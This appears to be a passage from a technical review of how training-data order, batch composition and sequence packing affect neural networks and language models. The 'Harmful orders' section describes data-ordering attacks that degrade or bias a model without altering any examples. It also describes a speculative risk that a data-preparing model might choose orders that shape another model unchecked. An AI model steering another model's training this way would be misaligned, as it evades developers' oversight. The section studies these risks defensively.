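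LAME can exploit batch composition without batch normalisation. It leaves the network unchanged and corrects the output probabilities for a whole batch together, favouring the same label for inputs with similar features. This helps when those inputs share a class and slightly hurts when they don't. Using batch composition this way is fair if inputs will also be grouped by class in practice, as they may be in video, but a test with artificially grouped images can exaggerate the benefit.

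Gong and colleagues designed NOTE to remove the dependence. It normalises each image with the population statistics and corrects them only if the image's own statistics differ greatly. This step alone gave an error of 24.6% in either order. NOTE also keeps a small memory of past inputs, balanced over time and across predicted classes, and adapts to that instead of the latest batch. The memory relies on predicted labels, which may be wrong, but in these tests it was good enough to imitate a shuffled stream.

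### When only the size of the batch matters

Language models can also give different answers to the same request depending on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with the random choice of words turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

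The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. In matrix multiplication, the order of additions depends partly on batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, even after some optimisation.

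This isn't leakage, because the order of additions depends on the number of requests, not on what they contain. That follows from how the routines work. The Feynman experiment alone doesn't prove it, since every request had the same prompt. The rounding error would be the same whatever the other examples were, so a model can't learn the label of one example from it.

The differences can still affect results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number of GPUs can significantly alter a model's responses. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, are especially sensitive because a small early difference can change the later steps and the final answer.

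Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates answers and then trains on them. The programs for generating and training round differently, so the model effectively learns from answers by a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this. Training was stable when the researchers either reweighted the answers to compensate or made the two programs produce identical numbers.

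## Can the order of training steps change what a network learns?

Order affects even networks that have no memory of earlier examples and no layers that mix the examples in a batch, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In the earlier single-weight case, swapping the two examples changed the final weight. In ordinary training, this effect makes two runs on the same data in different orders come out slightly different. Researchers disagree about whether a well-chosen order can do much more than that.

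### Why two steps don't commute

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the loss on batches A and B at the starting weights $w$, and $\eta$ for the step size, which engineers call the learning rate. A step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. To find the gradient on B at the new weights, one needs the Hessian $H_B$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. The gradient gives the slope of the loss along each weight, and the Hessian gives the rate at which each slope changes as each weight changes. A small move $\Delta$ therefore changes the gradient on B by about $H_B\Delta$, which for $\Delta = -\eta g_A$ is $-\eta H_B g_A$. Subtracting $\eta$ times the new gradient gives the weights after both steps:

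$$w_{AB} \approx w - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A.$$

Exchanging A and B gives the result for the other order, and the difference is

$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

In the one-weight example, both Hessians are 1, the gradients are −1 and +1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The formula gives −0.5, which is exactly the difference between the result with A first (−0.25) and the result with B first (+0.25). Halving the learning rate cuts the effect of a swap to a quarter.

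An epoch contains one such term for every pair of batches. For $n$ steps in the order $\pi$, *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) gives the expansion

$$w_n = w - \eta \sum_{i} g_i + \eta^2 \sum_{s<t} H_{\pi(t)}\, g_{\pi(s)} + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The first sum is the same for every order. In the second, two batches $i$ and $j$ contribute $H_i g_j$ if $j$ comes first and $H_j g_i$ if $i$ does. Reversing the order switches every pair, so the average over an order and its reverse contains half of each term and is the same for every order. An order and its reverse therefore differ from this average by equal and opposite amounts.

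The deviations therefore tend to cancel under random reshuffling. Over 500 epochs, their sum grows to only about 22 (the square root of 500) times the size of a single deviation. If the gradients and Hessians stayed the same, a fixed order would repeat the same deviation every epoch, and the sum would reach 500 times its size. But the gradients and Hessians change as the weights move, so the advantage of a fixed order is smaller and hard to predict.

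Random reshuffling acts on average like a mild penalty on differences between the gradients of individual examples, according to a result by Smith and colleagues cited in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025). *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) likewise shows that reshuffling is locally equivalent to taking an extra step on such a penalty. Shuffling therefore has a lasting effect of its own, but that effect doesn't favour any particular order.

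Most networks train with momentum or AdamW, which move the weights along a running average of recent gradients, instead of the plain steps in these formulas. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that this makes order matter more. With a typical momentum setting, the first gradient in a window of 16 steps has had 81.5% of its full effect by the end of the window, and the last has had only 10%, so swapping these two gradients changes the result in proportion to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. In tests on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, halving the learning rate cut the effect of order to a half with momentum and to a quarter without it. The late gradients have the rest of their effect after the window, so much of this difference evens out over a long shuffled run.

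Data order can still change the result of a close comparison. Sweeney trained a small Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders for each. At the two higher learning rates, the average difference between the mixtures was smaller than the variation from order alone. Comparing one run of each mixture gave the opposite of the average result 33% of the time at one rate and 44% at the other. The differences in loss were only about 0.001, so this matters mainly to researchers who choose between nearly equal methods from one run of each.

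### Addition modulo 9,973

In a March 2026 paper, LeDoux makes the much larger claim that order is an information channel that can determine whether a network learns a task at all. The evidence comes from addition modulo 9,973, which works like adding hours on a 9,973-hour clock. There are about 99.5 million possible pairs of numbers to add. A small transformer trained on 300,000 of them, or 0.3%, in batches of 256, and was then tested on a million pairs that weren't in the training data.

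LeDoux trained the network four times with the same starting weights, training pairs and settings, changing only the order of the pairs. One run used a "stride" order, which sorted the pairs by the remainder when the first number is divided by 99, and then by the first number itself. The first numbers ran 0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199 and so on, with each number repeated about 30 times.

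| Order of the training pairs | Same in every epoch? | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride of 99 | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| One random order | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| New random order each time | No | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | Yes | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Random guessing would be correct 0.01% of the time. The network trained on reshuffled pairs had memorised all of them but could rarely add unseen pairs correctly. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer hadn't learned even its training pairs.

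Networks that learn this kind of addition usually place the numbers around circles, so that adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. A circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $a$ at an angle of $360° \times ka/9973$, so counting from 0 to 9,972 goes around it $k$ times. Because 9,973 is prime, every frequency from 1 upwards suits the task equally well. With the stride order, the strongest frequency was 101 by the third epoch, and the network later began using 202, 404, 808 and further doublings.

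The number 101 is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. In short runs with strides of 50 and 150, the strongest frequencies were 199 and 66, which match the same calculation. With the stride of 99, the frequency was 101 for all six random seeds that LeDoux tried, although each seed gave different starting weights and training pairs. With the fixed random order, the network first settled on 2,205, which has no connection with 99.

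No single training pair contains the stride, so LeDoux's arrangement of the data clearly influenced the solution. But this differs from the shortcuts in earlier sections, where foragers could follow the alternation and ignore the food. This network learned to add, and it passed the test on pairs that had no useful order. The arrangement selected one of many equally good solutions and apparently helped the network reach it, but the network still learned addition from the content of the pairs.

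### Order of steps or composition of batches?

LeDoux attributes the result to the Hessian terms between consecutive batches. However, cutting a fixed sequence into batches of 256 also fixes which pairs share a batch. LeDoux treats this grouping and the order of the batches as a single object and leaves separating their effects to later work.

Batch composition alone might be enough to favour frequency 101. Each first number occurs about 30 times, so a batch in the stride order contains only about nine different first numbers, each 99 above the last. On the circle of frequency 101, a step of 99 goes around once and ends less than one degree from where it began. All the first numbers in a batch therefore lie within about eight degrees of each other on that circle, while on most other circles they are spread out. This would remain true if the batches came in random order.

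Sorting by answer also means that each batch contains only eight or nine neighbouring answers out of 9,973, and the next batch contains different ones. This is an extreme version of training on all the cats and then all the dogs, and it fails for the same reason.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the question by keeping the same batches but shuffling their sequence in every epoch. If the network still learned to add, the order of the steps would not be the cause. The result with the fixed random order is harder to explain by batch composition because its batches have no designed pattern, but the same 256 pairs still occur together in every epoch, which might matter too.

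The reshuffled run used only one seed. This is a small weakness, since all six runs with a fixed random order succeeded and luck can hardly explain the gap between 0.30% and 99.5%. The choice of settings is a greater concern, because LeDoux reports only one value of weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, for the large task. In a smaller version with 97 numbers, reshuffled training took 253 epochs with that value and 1,776 with a tenth of it. The best setting for reshuffling may well differ from the best one for a fixed order, so a fair comparison would tune each separately.

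The smaller version also shows how much the benefit depends on a shortage of data. With 2,500 of the 9,409 possible pairs for training, the two fixed orders and random reshuffling all succeeded, so the benefit was limited to a useful gain in speed. The fixed random order was 9% faster than reshuffling with the stronger weight decay and 32% faster with the weaker one, averaged over five seeds.

LeDoux also suggests that reshuffling causes most of the delay in "grokking", where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Reshuffling can't be the whole explanation, because the delay also occurs in networks that process all their training pairs in every step, which leaves no order to reshuffle. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) studies such networks, and LeDoux acknowledges these cases. The stride order also shortened the delay without removing it. By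 about epoch 140, the network got 90% of its training pairs right but still fewer than 5% of the new ones.

### How much of the gradient depends on order

LeDoux also tried to measure the channel directly. At chosen epochs, he saved the weights and ran three extra epochs from the same point, each with a new random order. He used the average gradient of these three runs to estimate the part that doesn't depend on order. He counted the rest of the real epoch's gradient, at right angles to this estimate, as the ordering component, which made up 83–89% of the gradient's squared length.

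This figure is probably too high, although LeDoux argues that it is a lower bound. Three shuffles give only a noisy estimate of the direction their gradients share, and a gradient has a smaller projection onto a noisy direction than onto the true one. The part missed by the projection is then wrongly attributed to order. One can estimate the error for the reshuffled run, because its real epoch is a fourth random shuffle. If the random parts of the four gradients are unrelated, the measured share of 87% corresponds to a true share of about 74%.

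Even 74% is a large share, but the share doesn't measure learning. It was 83% for the stride order, which led to success, 87% for the reshuffled network, which learned almost nothing general, and 89% for the order that failed completely. A large share means that another order would have produced a quite different gradient over an epoch, but that difference may not last or help. Sweeney similarly notes that order can account for much of the gradient at each step and still have little effect on where training ends.

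A separate measurement of single steps is even less convincing. LeDoux calculated the Hessian term and added it to the observed gradient to reconstruct what the gradient would have been without it. The Hessian term and the reconstructed gradient pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, which the paper presents as a striking geometric fact. But they differ only by the observed gradient, which was 30 to 55 times shorter than either, so they had to be nearly parallel. A Hessian term that much larger than the observed gradient also suggests that the approximation doesn't hold for steps of this size.

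No independent group seems to have replicated the experiment yet. Replication should be easy, because LeDoux has published the code, seeds and final weights, and the main results take less than 36 hours on one graphics processor.

### Order in a pretrained model

The closest thing to a rebuttal is an experiment on a language model that already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with whole-number answers. Half of the training problems had the correct answer, and half had the correct answer plus one. The model then answered 200 new problems four times each, and Chen counted how many answers were correct and how many were one too high.

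When the two halves were mixed within each batch, the model gave the correct answer 31.0% of the time and the shifted one 21.8% of the time. When all the correct examples came first and all the shifted ones afterwards, the figures were 6.7% and 44.5%. The total hardly changed, from 52.8% to 51.3%, so the model could still solve about as many problems but had mostly adopted the form of answer it saw last. An ordinary test, which counts only correct answers, would make this look like a collapse in ability.

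Chen compared ten orders, from full mixing to two separate halves, and only complete separation made a large difference. With complete separation, the shifted form made up 87% of the solved answers, compared with 41–49% for the other nine orders. The effect of order practically disappeared when the prompt stated which form to use. This makes sense because an ordinary test problem doesn't indicate which form is wanted, so training order can influence the choice.

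These runs used a common schedule in which the learning rate falls gradually to zero along a cosine curve. When Chen repeated them with a constant rate, the share of shifted answers varied by 0.22 across the eight most finely mixed orders, compared with 0.04 under the falling rate. The one-weight example shows why. With a constant step size, the last example has more influence. With a step of 1 followed by a step of ½, training ends at exactly 0 in either order, because the smaller second step gives both examples equal influence. A falling learning rate has a similar averaging effect, though over a long run it usually doesn't balance the examples so exactly.

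Chen accepts LeDoux's result and suggests that order strongly affects an untrained network but only weakly affects one that has already learned a great deal. This is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. LeDoux's learning rate was scheduled to fall over 5,000 epochs, and the two successful runs finished so early that it had dropped by only about 2% and 4%. They therefore trained at a nearly constant rate, the condition in which order mattered more in Chen's experiment too.

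### Easy examples first

When Bengio and colleagues proposed curriculum learning in 2009, they reported that training on easy examples before hard ones could make training faster and improve results on new data. Later studies have not reliably reproduced the benefit, partly because a curriculum usually changes more than the order. A typical curriculum starts with a small set of easy examples and gradually adds harder ones, so the network repeats the easy examples more often and the amount of data grows during training.

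In *When Do Curricula Work*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) separated these effects in thousands of image classification runs. They compared ordinary training with easy-to-hard curricula, hard-to-easy curricula, and random ones, which grew the data set in the same way but didn't order the examples by difficulty. With clean labels and the usual training time, all three gave at most a marginal benefit. Curricula did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong. The researchers attributed most of the remaining benefits to the changing size of the data set. LeDoux correctly objects that they reshuffled the examples within each stage and so didn't test fixed orders, but this objection doesn't show that difficulty is what matters.

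A poor baseline can also make a curriculum look good. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) includes a small experiment that tested several orders for training a language model, including one based on the traditional sequence of the 64 hexagrams in the *I Ching*. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of new text, so lower is better.

| Order of the batches | Bits per byte |
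|---|---|
| As the data loader delivers them | 1.719 |
| Stored in a buffer, not reordered | 1.680 |
| King Wen sequence | 1.662 |
| Easy to hard | 1.632 |
| Hard to easy | 1.627 |
| Random | 1.614 |

"Easy to hard" did better than the first row, but the opposite order did slightly better still and a random order did best, so the improvement isn't good evidence that the curriculum worked. The paper suggests that the loader packs texts in a way that makes neighbouring batches similar, and that any disruption helps. That doesn't explain why merely storing the batches also improved the score, by 0.039, though differences of that size may be partly noise.

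Stopping a curriculum early also has the side effect of selecting data, because it leaves out the hardest examples, which are often the worst ones too. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested for this in language-model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers took three curricula that had peaked early, shuffled the data each had used up to its peak, and trained again. The shuffled subsets beat random training on the full data, so filtering explains part of the gain. The ordered versions did better still, which suggests that order contributed as well. However, the comparison favours the ordered runs, because the researchers chose these curricula and stopping points for how well the ordered runs did there.

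Other recent results give little support for training strictly from easy to hard. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) divided images into five groups by difficulty and trained networks on the groups in various orders. For one network the best order was 2, 3, 5, 1, 4, with the easiest group second to last, while another network's accuracy hardly depended on the order. When several orders are tried, one can come out best by chance even if order has no effect. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that language models go through the same broad phases of learning in every order tested, and that a curriculum mainly changes which data the model sees in each phase.

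Curricula also seem to do little to improve reasoning when used after pretraining. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* tested them on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, where the number of reasoning steps clearly measures difficulty. The curricula had no robust advantage over random order across several model families, with either supervised or reinforcement learning. Results may differ for less tidy problems, where it is unclear what "difficult" means. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues distinguish five aspects of difficulty, including how hard a problem is and how much it surprises the model.

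### Curricula and the learning rate

A curriculum also determines which examples the network sees while the learning rate is high, and this can reverse the result of a comparison with random order. Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens. A curriculum beat random order at a constant learning rate, but its advantage shrank when the rate decreased during training, as it usually does.

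*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the most thorough test, with over 250 runs. The test concerns mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which developers add a smaller amount of more valuable data. The main model had 630 million weights and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on 21 billion more tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematical text. The researchers varied when the mathematics appeared and measured the final loss on mathematics.

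Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but saving all the mathematics for the end worked better when the rate was constant. The data and the amount of training were the same, so testing only one learning-rate schedule would have led to a general conclusion that the other contradicts. Loss was lowest when the rate stayed high after the mathematics appeared and fell only near the end. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, and the best reduction took up the last 10–40% of the period with mathematics.

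Two opposing effects probably explain this. Later training partly overwrites what a network learned earlier, which favours putting the best data last. But if the learning rate is already close to zero, the last examples barely change the weights. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller comparison that fits this explanation. Raising the share of carefully selected data in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped quickly. With a cosine schedule, the same change slightly lowered the score.

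Testing a finished model on its own training batches, in their original order, can show the best position for valuable data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) plots the loss on each batch, and the lowest point shows where training had the strongest lasting effect. In experiments that retrained models with high-quality data in different tenths of the run, the best position was at that low point, which with some schedules came well before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that when the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the final phase.

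Moving valuable data to a better moment in training can improve a model even if that data is no easier or harder than the rest. To credit difficulty for a curriculum's gains, a researcher therefore needs to show that the curriculum beats a random one whose training set grows at the same rate, that it beats a shuffled version of the same subset, and that its advantage holds under a different learning-rate schedule. Few reported gains have passed all three tests.

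### Orders computed from gradients

An algorithm can also choose the order from the gradients, without any notion of difficulty. The best-known example is GraB, which Lu, Guo and De Sa (2022) designed to make training converge faster than random reshuffling does. The idea is to keep the running total of the gradients close to what an average batch would give, so that the weights never stray far in the direction of a few unusual examples. In symbols, a good order $\pi$ keeps

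$$\max_k \left\| \sum_{t=1}^{k} \left(g_{\pi(t)} - \bar g\right) \right\|$$

small, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. Suppose four examples differ from the average by +1, +1, −1 and −1. In that order, the running total reaches 2. If the signs alternate, it never exceeds 1. Calculating all the gradients before each epoch would be expensive, so GraB uses those from the previous epoch to arrange the next one.

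GraB converged faster than random reshuffling on image classification and language tasks. LeDoux takes this as a sign that useful orders exist well beyond modular addition. This result is rather weak support for an information channel, because GraB makes the deviations of individual examples cancel sooner, while the stride order is supposed to make their effects add up. Converging faster to a similar solution is also a smaller achievement than learning something that reshuffled training misses. Rajput and colleagues proved that the gap between the best order and a random one can be exponentially large for some classes of functions and zero for others.

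### Harmful orders

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed that someone who controls only the order of the training data can degrade a model or bias its behaviour without altering any examples. The loss in accuracy ranged from a few percentage points to most of what the model would otherwise have achieved. Checking the examples can't reveal such an attack, because every image and label is genuine.

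LeDoux worries more about orders that nobody intends to be harmful. Developers increasingly use one model to prepare training data for another. If they reward the first model for the second one's progress, the first might learn to choose orders that speed up learning and also shape the second model in ways nobody has checked. This is speculative, since no experiment has shown it happening, and the evidence that a network can learn so much from order comes from a single artificial task. Still, LeDoux proposes a precaution that takes little effort, which is to have a separate process, outside the first model's control, shuffle the data before training.

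## Do language models retain the order of their training data?

A trained language model usually predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, even if the data came in random order. The difference is far too small to notice in a single text but becomes clear over many thousands.

### Recognising a model by its training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this effect to test where a model came from. Suppose Alice has released a language model and suspects that Bob's chatbot is a modified copy. She takes a random sample of her training texts, finds out how probable Bob's model considers each one, and checks whether those probabilities rise with the texts' position in her training run. (A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of erased writing.)

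Random shuffling is what makes this test rigorous. If Bob trained his model independently, it can't reflect the order that Alice's computer drew at random, even if the two models share most of their data. Any correlation would then be luck, and statisticians know how large a lucky correlation is likely to be. For a small correlation $\rho$ over $n$ texts, the distance from zero in standard deviations is roughly

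$$t \approx \rho\sqrt{n}.$$

The measured correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 over 100,000 texts lies about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, which would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tests. Over a million texts, the same correlation lies 10 standard deviations from zero, and the probability falls to about $10^{-23}$. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so Kuditipudi and colleagues also compare Bob's model with an independent reference model. This reduces the number of texts they need about tenfold.

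They tested the Pythia models, which researchers trained on a text collection called the Pile, either in its original form or with duplicates removed ("deduped"). Each p-value in the table, calculated from 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, is the probability that luck alone would produce such a strong correlation with the order of that version.

| Model | Order of the original Pile | Order of the deduped Pile |
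|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | $9.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.15 |
| Pythia-12B | $1.3 \times 10^{-184}$ | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | 0.96 | $5.4 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| Pythia-12B-deduped | 0.93 | $7.6 \times 10^{-158}$ |
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped | $1.2 \times 10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |

The last model matches the wrong column, apparently because its developers trained it on the original Pile, contrary to its documentation. Researchers had been using the model to study how training works.

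The trace also survives a lot of further training. For 35 of 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open family of models, the p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower. Three Pythia versions had p-values above $10^{-5}$, and these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 4.5–5.6 compared with about 3 for the original model. Bob can therefore hide the origin of his model, but perhaps only by damaging it. In one OLMo model, the order of the first epoch was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens, although detecting it took 64 million tokens of queries.

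These p-values measure certainty, not effect size. The value for Pythia-6.9B, $4.2 \times 10^{-142}$, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, so training order explains less than 1% of the variation between texts.

### Activations that line up by recency

A small model can retain a much stronger trace of the order of its training data if it learns the data in separate stages. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, such as "xyzab", so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, on one group after another, for five epochs each. The training data had four questions with answers for each alias, such as when the person was born.

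They then gave the model questions it hadn't trained on, such as "What does xyzab mean?", and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They averaged the activations over each group and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay on a nearly straight line, in the order the model had trained on the groups.

The horizontal axis of the plane was the average difference between the first group and the last, which guarantees that those two end up far apart but not that the four groups in between fall in order. An axis calculated from only the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in the right order. Four fine-tuning runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines, which the researchers take as a sign that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

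Group averages can line up even if the groups overlap too much to place a single alias. To test whether individual aliases could be placed, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorising aliases. The probes were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With more natural aliases and more varied sentences, they were right about 80% of the time. When the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, accuracy was 50%, as expected.

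Further experiments clarified what the probes detect:

- Retraining on an early group as a seventh stage moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line. The last exposure therefore matters more than the first.
- Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it towards the recent end.
- After 30 more epochs on all the groups mixed together, the averages were still in their original order, and the probes were still right about 63% of the time (60% with the natural aliases).

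The first two results would make sense if the direction measured how familiar an alias is, since both recent and repeated training increase familiarity. The third is harder to explain, because by then the model had trained on every group equally recently. The researchers suggest that nothing in the mixed training pushed the model to remove the old distinction. Their word for this signal, "timestamp", makes it sound more precise than it is.

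A probe might only detect that the model is more confident about recent aliases, or that its activations are larger. So the researchers measured 13 statistics for each alias, six of the activations and seven of the model's output. They sorted the aliases into bins by these statistics and discarded some until earlier and recent aliases were equally common in every bin. Probes trained on the balanced data did about as well as probes trained on an equally small random sample, except at two of the last ten token positions. At one other position, the sizes of the activations had identical distributions in the two groups, yet the probes were still right about 70% of the time. Balancing measures of confidence over longer continuations lowered the probes' accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so confidence probably accounts for some of it. The researchers balanced the two sets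 of statistics separately, not all 13 together, and familiarity may take forms that none of the statistics capture.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. The probe was trained with the correct stages as labels, which the model never had. The researchers also took a model that had learned its aliases in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" It was right 79.8% of the time about aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The rest of the network can therefore use the signal after fine-tuning, but the researchers don't claim that it does so in ordinary use.

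The trace seems to attach to the person rather than to individual texts. When every alias appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes were only about 60% accurate at identifying the stage in which the model had seen a particular question. After mixed training, they could no longer do this.

### Recovery before a document returns

In the experiments so far, order left a trace but gave the model no advantage. In *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a fixed order also reduced the loss. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in the same order for five epochs, taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. No two articles appeared in the model's context together, and plain gradient descent doesn't store earlier gradients, so only the weights could carry information from one article to the next.

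Networks usually forget an example gradually while they train on others. In the second epoch, the loss on the first article did rise at first, but it peaked at about the 60th article and then fell. By the time the first article came round again, the model had regained more than half of what it had forgotten, and the same happened with the other articles. When the researchers shuffled the order in every epoch, the loss kept rising until the article returned. They call the effect anticipatory recovery and measure it as

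$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{max}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{max}} - \ell_{\text{after}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{after}}$ is the loss just after training on an article, $\ell_{\text{max}}$ the highest loss before the model returns to it, and $\ell_{\text{before}}$ the loss at the moment of return. If the loss rises from 0.5 to 2.0 and then falls to 1.1, the recovery is 60%.

Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million weights. Models with random starting weights also showed the effect, but more weakly, and only if they were wide and deep enough. The table gives the average loss on each article just before the model trained on it again.

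| Size of the Pythia model | Fixed order | Shuffled every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model. Each article $i$ is a list of numbers $x_i$, which a slowly changing matrix $P$ turns into a representation $Px_i$. A second set of weights, $w$, adapts quickly. In the simplest version, the loss on article $i$ is

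$$\ell_i = \tfrac12\|Px_i - w\|^2.$$

When training reaches an article, $w$ equals the representation of the previous article. Training moves the current article's representation a little towards $w$, then sets $w$ equal to that representation. Each article's representation therefore moves a little closer to the one before it. Because the first article follows the last, the representations gradually form a circle in the order of training. As training nears the end of the list, $w$ approaches the first article's representation, so the loss on that article falls before the model trains on it again.

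The language models behaved similarly. The weights of the last layer traced a spiral with one full turn per epoch. Training on an article helped the model with the article before it almost as much as with the one after it. This suggests that the model had come to treat neighbouring articles as similar, rather than learned to predict what comes next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model doesn't explain why language models show the effect more strongly than other networks.

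Old knowledge can also come back when the training order does not repeat. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a transformer facts about two sets of fictitious people, and then fine-tuned it only on new people whose answers resembled those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and then slowly declined. Early in fine-tuning, all the model's representations shifted together towards the kinds of answers the new facts required, which made the first set inaccessible without erasing it. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shift interfered, because normalisation shrank the individual part of each representation. Training therefore reversed the shift, and the old facts became accessible again.

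A loss that falls before a document returns therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned an order. Yang and colleagues' case is stronger because the same articles showed no recovery when their order was shuffled. But their setup differs greatly from ordinary pretraining, where a model usually takes one step on each batch and the order is random. With one step per article, they found only slight recovery, and only at a higher learning rate.

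### Packing documents into one sequence

Packing is a much more common way for documents to influence each other. A language model trains on sequences of a fixed length, say 8,192 tokens, but most documents are shorter. Filling the rest with blanks would waste computing time, so developers put several documents in one sequence, with a special token after each. They usually choose the documents at random, so a recipe may share a sequence with code.

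Under the usual causal mask, each token can attend to everything before it in the sequence, including other documents. Boundary masking, also called intra-document masking, limits attention to the token's own document. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, write the probability of a sequence as

$$P_{\text{causal}} = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}), \qquad P_{\text{masked}} = \prod_{d}\prod_{j} P(x_{d,j} \mid x_{d,1}, \ldots, x_{d,j-1}),$$

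where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the sequence and $x_{d,j}$ the $j$-th token of document $d$.

What a model can learn from neighbouring documents in a training sequence depends on how developers choose them. In a randomly packed sequence, the previous document contains no useful information about the next one, and the model has to learn to ignore it. If every sequence comes from a single source, the previous document hints at the next one's style and vocabulary. If the neighbours are on the same topic, they may also share names and facts.

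Zhao and colleagues compared these choices by training models with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens. The table gives the results for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the classification tasks, the models received 48 labelled examples in the prompt.

| Documents in each sequence | Perplexity, all sources | Perplexity, code | Accuracy, classification | Accuracy, factual questions |
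|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.07 | 7.50 | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| Same source | 8.85 | 7.01 | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| Similar content | 8.29 | 5.46 | 69.5% | 8.2% |
| Boundary mask | 8.08 | 5.01 | 71.2% | 11.0% |

Boundary masking gave the best result in every column and made training 4% slower. The largest improvement in perplexity was on code.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much attention went to irrelevant text. They joined two unrelated documents and found that, at the 256th token of the second, models trained without the mask still directed 45–52% of their attention to the first. The first document was also 256 tokens long, so evenly spread attention would put about 50% on it. By this measure, the models hardly distinguished relevant from irrelevant text. Attention doesn't always affect a prediction, but the higher perplexity suggests that some of the attention to irrelevant text did.

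Later work mostly supports masking, though with smaller gains. In an experiment for a Korean model, *KORMo* (2025) reports an average score of 44.5% with masking and 43.4% without it. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* also uses masking. Developers sometimes deliberately let the model attend across neighbouring documents when they are related. For example, the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes packing texts in different languages together so that the model can learn how the languages correspond. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), masking worked best for ordinary unrelated documents. But with news articles on shared topics, or web pages in the order a crawler collected them, removing the mask helped a lot if the model trained on the data for several epochs.

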